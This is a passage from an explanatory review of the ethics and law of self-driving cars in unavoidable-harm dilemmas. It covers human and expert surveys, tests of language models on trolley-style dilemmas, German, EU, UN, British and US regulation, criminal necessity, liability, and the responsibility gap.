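|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, text (Pflanzer and colleagues) | 2.07 | 2.73 | 1.08 |
| Ethicists, text (Cecchini and colleagues) | 1.06 | −1.37 | 1.97 |
| Ethicists, video (Cecchini and colleagues) | 3.72 | 1.66 | 0.13 |
| Students, 360-degree screen (Cecchini and colleagues) | 3.27 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The 2.07 comes from multiplying the published test statistic by its standard error, and the students' figures are for what they personally found acceptable.

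Good character raised the rating every time, but keeping the rule sometimes lowered it. Philosophers who read the scenarios in 2025 rated drivers who kept the rule 2.73 points higher than drivers who broke it. Ethicists who read nearly the same text rated rule-keepers 1.37 points lower, while ethicists who watched the video rated them higher. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation, but suggest that readers may have treated a minor offence, such as passing a stop sign, as only a breach of convention.

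A reversal of that size between similar groups is a good reason not to set a car's priorities from either result. Another problem is that one of the first study's two scenarios, about a man driving a cat to the vet, explained almost none of the variation in ratings. The videos may also have inflated the large effect of character, because they opened with striking scenes of cruelty to a child or a dog that could have drawn attention away from the driving. Every driver was human, so the experiments did not test whether people would judge an automated car as considerate or aggressive from the way it brakes and merges.

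In both 2025 and 2026, participants who favoured different moral theories gave broadly similar ratings. Cecchini and colleagues argue that this supports designing cars around shared judgments. Their argument is plausible for yellow lights and stop signs, where the main theories rarely disagree, but much less certain for the parked-van case, where the theories support different manoeuvres.

### How language models answer

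Researchers have also put these dilemmas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes an early test in which Kazuhiro Takemoto gave four models written versions of the Moral Machine's choices. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended this to 75 model versions, with between 0.27 billion and about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

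Most of the models answered 10,000 dilemmas each, and those that reason at length before answering did 5,000. Takemoto calculated the effect of each of the nine factors on a model's choices, just as Awad and colleagues had done for people. He then measured the model's distance from the human averages:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2}$$

Here $m_k$ is the effect of factor *k* on the model's choices and $h_k$ is its effect on people's. A distance of zero would mean that all nine effects matched.

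Larger models made judgments closer to people's, but the distance shrank slowly with size. It fell roughly in proportion to $S^{-0.10}$, where *S* is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters reduced it by about 21%, so halving it would take about a thousand times as many. Models that reasoned at length also came closer, especially among the smaller ones. Size explained only about half of the variation between models, and for commercial models Takemoto had to rely on published estimates of their size.

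A small distance does not show that a model's judgments are right. A model that matches people on every factor except age, which it ignores because it treats everyone equally, would have a distance of 0.49. A second model that copies the public's preference for the young, along with its preference for people of high status, would have a distance of zero. The measure ranks the second model higher, although Bigman and Gray's work suggests that many people would prefer the first. The human averages also combine countries that disagree, and they come from volunteers on a website. Larger models may have learned some of the published results from their training text.

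The format matters for models as well. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (March 2026) tested six models that accept text and pictures. They used general moral dilemmas, including the classic trolley case, and varied the number of people an action would save and kill. Each model received a dilemma as text, as a video-game-style picture, or as the model's own written description of the picture.

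Given a dilemma as text, most models were more likely to act when acting saved more people. LLaMA-3.2-90B, for example, acted with a probability of about 0.1 when this would kill ten people to save one, and about 0.6 when it would kill one to save ten. Given pictures, it acted with a probability between 0.30 and 0.35 regardless of how many people would be killed or saved. LLaVA-v1.6-34B almost never acted when given the text and almost always did when given the picture.

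The models could read the words in the pictures, and when they worked from their own descriptions of the pictures, most answered much as before. So the change seems to come from processing the image rather than from missing information. The six models are not the newest, and the larger of two related models was more consistent, so later systems may do better. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model's moral answers in text will carry over to camera images.

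Even a model that answered perfectly in both formats might be a bad driver. A written dilemma gives the model the number of people, their positions and the result of each action. Uber's software in Tempe had none of this information, so a rule about whom to spare would not have helped. A car in the parked-van case has to detect the cyclist, estimate the risks and carry out a manoeuvre within 0.8 s, and a questionnaire tests none of those abilities.

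### Answers that recur and answers that depend on the question

The preference for saving more people is the most robust finding. It appears in the American surveys, in the Moral Machine, among virtual drivers and in many of the expert interviews, so it would be hard to explain as a product of one method. However, Awad and colleagues found it weaker in collectivist cultures, and some experts rejected it.

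The Moral Machine and the virtual-reality experiment also both found a preference for the young, but both made people choose between two groups, and neither let them ask for equal treatment. This shared restriction could have distorted both results in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

People's willingness to sacrifice themselves depends on whether researchers ask what is moral, what they would buy, where they would steer or how much risk they would accept. Attitudes to traffic rules are just as unstable. Moral Machine visitors in all three clusters moderately favoured people who crossed legally, yet most virtual drivers were willing to drive onto a pavement. The ethicists reversed their preference between text and video.

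None of the robust findings settles the parked-van case. Braking and swerving left each endanger one person, so a preference for saving more people favors neither option unless people also count reducing the probability of death as saving. Meder's experiments, the closest to this case, suggest that many people would accept braking in lane even though swerving would put the cyclist at less risk than braking would put the pedestrian. But participants who judge a single emergency do not see the policy's effects across a fleet, and some might change their minds if they did.

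## What the law permits and who answers for the harm

A legislature can impose one policy on every car even when the public and the experts disagree. None seems to have done so for a case like the parked van. Germany has come closest, with ethical rules in 2017 and a statute in 2021.

### The German rules of 2017

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a group of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car industry managers and consumer representatives, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The following year, this group, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), published 20 rules. The first aim is prevention: engineers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise. If harm is unavoidable, a car must accept damage to animals or property to prevent injury to people. Rule 9 covers conflicts between people and has four parts:

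- A car may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not.

The second and third parts are hard to reconcile, and the members of the Ethics Commission could not agree on one explanation. Their report cites a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, on the grounds that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects. But the report also argues that a program which lowers every road user's risk equally is in everybody's interest, including those it later harms, because nobody knows beforehand who they will be.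 It rejects the conclusion that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but suggests that a car might be allowed to reduce the number of victims among people who are already in immediate danger.

The ban on offsetting comes from the German constitution's protection of human dignity. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2020) explains in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* that dignity rules out treating a person as an object or an interchangeable quantity, and that all people have equal worth. Allowing algorithms to decide over life and death could therefore seem to endorse the idea that some lives are worth less. However, the airliner is a poor model for most crashes, because shooting it down kills everyone aboard, whereas swerving left in the parked-van case exposes the cyclist to a 0.06 risk.

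Rule 9 appears to favour braking in that case, but this depends on who counts as involved. If the cyclist and the person in the parked car are uninvolved because they were safe until the car changed course, the car must not swerve towards either of them. But the rule refers to people who help create "mobility risks", and a cyclist on a public road arguably does. She would then lose this protection, and the aim of reducing injuries might support the left swerve. Even that is uncertain, because braking and swerving left each endanger one person, so the swerve would lower the probability of a death but not the number of people at risk.

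The Ethics Commission also doubted that anyone could write a general program for such choices. Under rule 8, a decision between one life and another depends on the actual situation, so engineers cannot standardise it in a way that is beyond ethical question.

### The 2021 statute

In 2021, the German parliament turned part of these rules into a technical requirement. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, a car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

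- Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weigh them by personal characteristics.

Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of people who did not create the risk. It also did not require cars to protect the larger group. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr then issued a more detailed decree, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). Under one of its provisions, a car may not rank the protection of other people below that of its occupants. This provision is known as the Mercedes rule, after a Mercedes manager who had said that the company's cars would put their occupants first.

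All three options in the parked-van case seem lawful under the statute. Swerving left gives the lowest expected harm, swerving right gives the lowest individual risk, and braking greatly reduces the harm compared with driving on. None of them depends on anyone's age or sex or puts property above life.

The Mercedes rule excludes only a car that gives extra weight to its passenger's life, which means setting *w* above 1 on the ethical knob. But an impartial car and a selfish one both swerve left here, so a regulator could tell them apart only by examining the software or testing it in other situations.

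The statute also seems to leave motorcyclists who wear helmets unprotected. A helmet is equipment, and it is doubtful whether it counts as a personal characteristic like age or physical constitution. If it doesn't, a car could lawfully steer towards the rider who wears one.

German law is more precise about what a car must do when it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, the car must stop in as safe a place as possible, switch on its hazard lights, and suggest manoeuvres to a human "technical supervisor". The supervisor decides whether to approve one, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and refuse it if it would endanger people. This procedure is too slow for a car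 that has only 0.8 s to act.

Few cars operate under these rules so far. Germany allows driverless cars only in approved operating areas. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop the feature that lets private cars drive themselves with a driver ready to take over, because of high costs and low demand.

### European, international and British rules

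The European Union has a binding rule much like the German one. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, forbids weighing people by personal characteristics or ranking those outside the vehicle below those inside. It also requires a car to take the vulnerability of road users into account. This might favour swerving right, because the person in the parked car is better protected than the pedestrian or the cyclist. But the risks in the table already reflect that protection, and counting it twice would need a separate justification. As of May 2026, manufacturers could still register only small series under the regulation, up to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year.

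The independent experts who advised the European Commission went less far on dilemmas. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) declined to prescribe a solution for every case and wanted the public to help work out the answers. They thought it could be difficult for a car to switch from generally reducing risk to a special program for dilemmas. Their report has no legal force. The EU's AI Act is binding, but *According to Whose Morals?* says it requires transparency, human oversight and accountability without prescribing what a machine should choose.

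ISO 39003, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization, is voluntary guidance on the ethics of safety in fully autonomous vehicles. It gives designers a list of ethical considerations for the decision-making process but does not specify which outcome the process should reach, so a manufacturer could follow it and still choose any of the three options.

The United Nations rules are much more specific about steering. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. Hölzer lists three conditions that a car must meet before it may swerve to avoid a collision:

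- Swerving is at least as safe as braking, both for the occupants and for other road users.
- The car will not hit another vehicle or road user on its new path.
- The swerve will not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

A car that followed these conditions would brake in the parked-van case, because either swerve could cause a second collision. The regulation would not formally apply there, since it covers only roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited. A broader UN regulation on automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026. Its draft relies mainly on a safety case, which is the manufacturer's documented argument that the system is safe enough. Regulators then check that argument.

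Great Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but the government plans to have the full scheme in force only in the second half of 2027. The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making roads safer with these vehicles than without them. The Act contains no rule on whom a car should endanger when harm is unavoidable. A careful driver would probably brake for a pedestrian, so the first aim gives some support to braking. But both aims concern overall safety, so they would not stop a fleet from shifting harm from passengers to cyclists unless the principles also cover how harm is distributed.

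### The United States

No federal or state law appears to contain a specific rule for moral dilemmas. States decide whether and how automated cars may operate. NHTSA, the federal regulator, oversees vehicle safety and recalls and is still drafting its performance standards.

Arizona's 2021 law is typical of state requirements. If the driving system fails, the car must reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning one that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not finish the trip. This requirement covers system failure but not a working car that has to endanger somebody. For now, American manufacturers choose their own priorities in that situation and may have to defend them in court.

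The lack of a rule has some advantages. Engineers can improve their methods without waiting for a change in the law, and a bad rule would affect every car at once. But it also means that companies don't have to publish the decisions they make about other people's lives.

### Why necessity fits badly

Criminal law already has a defence for people who cause harm to prevent something worse. In 1915, the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop and will kill somebody whichever way he steers. Kohler thought the driver should certainly not be punished for steering towards one person and away from another. In 1951, Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway freight wagon from a crowded passenger train onto a siding, where it kills three workers, as he knew it would. Welzel thought the official was not culpable.

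German lawyers distinguish two ways of reaching that result. An act is justified if it is lawful in the circumstances, and excused if it is unlawful but the person does not deserve blame. Under German law, saving several lives does not justify killing one person, but it may excuse the person who kills. The Ethics Commission relied on this distinction in rule 8 when it wrote that a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably.

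Other countries set different limits on the necessity defence. In 1884, English judges rejected it for shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy. The American Model Penal Code, which many states have used as a template, allows the defence when the harm avoided is greater than the harm caused.

Welzel's official has seconds to decide, with identifiable people in front of him, while a programmer writes a rule for a whole fleet before anyone is in danger. The programmer's company also chose to put the car on the road, and the law is less lenient toward people who escape a danger at someone else's expense if they helped create it.

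The best argument for extending the defence is that the programmer's decision takes effect when people are in immediate danger. It would be strange to excuse a driver who swerves in panic and saves five people, but convict an engineer who, after careful thought, programmed the car to do the same. In *Der Weichensteller 4.0*, whose title recalls Welzel's railway official, Wörner questions the claim that existing criminal law has no fitting answer for programmers.

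The opposing argument is that the law excuses the driver because nobody can expect a frightened person to weigh lives correctly in half a second. An engineer is not under that pressure and can ask regulators what is allowed before the car is sold. This argument seems stronger, at least against excusing the engineer. It shows that the law should specify beforehand whether the engineer's choice is permitted, but not that the choice was wrong.

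The German legal doctrine of permitted risk may fit better. Under it, a person who takes proper care in an accepted activity is not negligent merely because the activity sometimes kills. Makers of ordinary cars already depend on something like this, since they know that some of their customers will kill people while driving. The doctrine would easily cover a car that brakes as hard as it can, but it is less certain to cover one designed to steer towards a cyclist who had been safe.

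### Who pays after a crash

Compensation is much more settled than criminal responsibility. In Germany, an injured person may have claims against four parties.

| Party | When it must pay |
|---|---|
| Keeper, usually the owner or the company operating the car | Whenever operating the car causes injury or damage, even without fault |
| Driver of a car that may ask for a handover | Unless the driver proves that he or she took proper care |
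| Technical supervisor of a driverless car | If the supervisor negligently or deliberately failed in a monitoring duty |
| Manufacturer | If the product was defective, or if the manufacturer was negligent |

The keeper can avoid liability only in cases of force majeure, an outside event such as a natural disaster. A software failure does not normally qualify. The victim can also claim directly from the keeper's insurer. In the parked-van case, the cyclist or the pedestrian's family would therefore not have to prove that the car chose the wrong manoeuvre. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the main remaining difficulty is how insurers and manufacturers should divide the cost.

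Liability rules can also influence what companies want a car to do. A German court can reduce the compensation for a person who was partly at fault. Suppose it would halve the compensation for the careless pedestrian but award the full amount for the cyclist. If full compensation for a death is 1, the expected cost is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 for braking and 0.06 for swerving left. An insurer would prefer the car to brake, although braking causes more deaths. The Munich planner's responsibility term has a similar effect, but its designers intend it.

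Manufacturers will probably face more claims. The Ethics Commission expected responsibility to move from drivers to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the rules. It also wanted manufacturers to keep monitoring and improving cars after delivery. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. A cyclist could then argue that a car designed to swerve towards her was defective. The manufacturer could reply that any other design would have put somebody at greater risk, and a court might have to decide the moral question that the legislature left open.

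Under British law, victims claim from the insurer first, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Under the 2024 Act, a company, normally the manufacturer or software developer, must answer to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drove itself. In the United States, victims mostly depend on state law and usually have to prove negligence or a defect, which can be expensive when the evidence is inside a company's software.

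### The responsibility gap

Compensating victims does not settle who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn can leave a responsibility gap, because people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it. The makers of a learning machine may be unable to control or predict its behaviour, and the machine itself cannot bear responsibility, so there may be nobody to blame. John Danaher added in 2016 that victims and their families often want to see a guilty person punished, and insurance cannot satisfy that wish.

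Critics deny that the responsibility gap exists, or at least that it is large. Sven Nyholm argues that responsibility for automated cars lies with the people who set their goals, monitor their performance and update them, because the cars act under those people's supervision. In 2021, Daniel Tigard rejected the idea that technology creates a special gap. He argued that people have several ways of holding one another responsible, and that at least some of these still apply when new machines are involved.

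Programmed dilemmas are among the weakest examples of a responsibility gap. Engineers who rank a cyclist's safety above a pedestrian's can foresee that some pedestrian will eventually be harmed as a result, even if they cannot know who or when. Matthias's argument applies better to software that learned its priorities from examples, because nobody may have noticed those priorities before the crash. Even then, a company could be responsible for failing to test how the car behaves in such cases before selling it.

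Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. Hundreds of people may have contributed to a car's software, but the person supervising the car is easy to identify. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. After the death in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator, not Uber. The charge had some basis, since she had been looking away from the road, but she had not designed the one-second delay in braking. Remote supervisors could be in a similar position if a company gives them more vehicles than they can watch.

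### Paulo and Kirchmair's proposal

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, want the law, rather than manufacturers or owners, to determine how self-driving cars act in accidents. They argue that society has to choose a plan for accidents because cars can now follow one, whereas human drivers relied on reflexes. According to Hölzer's description of their main recommendations, risk reduction is the overarching principle. A car should also put people before animals and property, ignore personal characteristics, save the greater number, respect traffic rules, and avoid active interference and deliberate killing as far as possible.

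They add that regulation "needs to talk to code", including by specifying how software should treat probabilities, but should still leave engineers enough freedom to find good technical solutions.

Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote his review as a doctoral researcher. He praises the book for combining philosophy, law and surveys, but his main complaint is that it lacks an engineer's perspective. Paulo and Kirchmair defend trolley cases by setting probabilities aside, then ask regulators to consider them but don't explain how. Current sensors also cannot reliably detect a person's age or status, and cannot always count the people in a group.

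Hölzer also questions the evidence for what Paulo and Kirchmair call perhaps their most important finding, that people prefer to protect the larger group. They report that when participants in Bigman and Gray's study could choose equal treatment, 81.6% still wanted to save more lives and 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer reads the study's supplementary data as showing the reverse, with 81.6% for equal treatment. If he is right, the finding is much less secure, although other experiments that forced people to choose between groups still support it.

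Hölzer concludes that braking should be the default until cars can predict the results of a swerve well enough. He argues that this fits Paulo and Kirchmair's own principles, because braking adds the least uncertainty, interferes the least and usually complies with traffic law. He also notes that 53.1% of participants in the same study preferred to spare people who obeyed the rules, even when they could choose equal treatment. Braking is also easier for manufacturers to build and to defend in court, but his reasons do not depend on that.

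The recommendations still conflict in the parked-van case, because reducing risk favours swerving left if the estimates are reliable, while avoiding active interference favours braking. Making risk reduction the overarching principle does not settle how much extra risk a car should accept to avoid interfering. A law could settle this by setting a minimum reduction in expected deaths. Suppose it let a car endanger an uninvolved person only if this cut expected deaths by at least half. Swerving left cuts them by 40% and swerving right by 30%, so the car would have to brake. If the law required a cut of only a third, the car could swerve left but not right. Such a rule would be precise enough for software, but it would work only if the car could reliably tell a 40% reduction from a 30% one.
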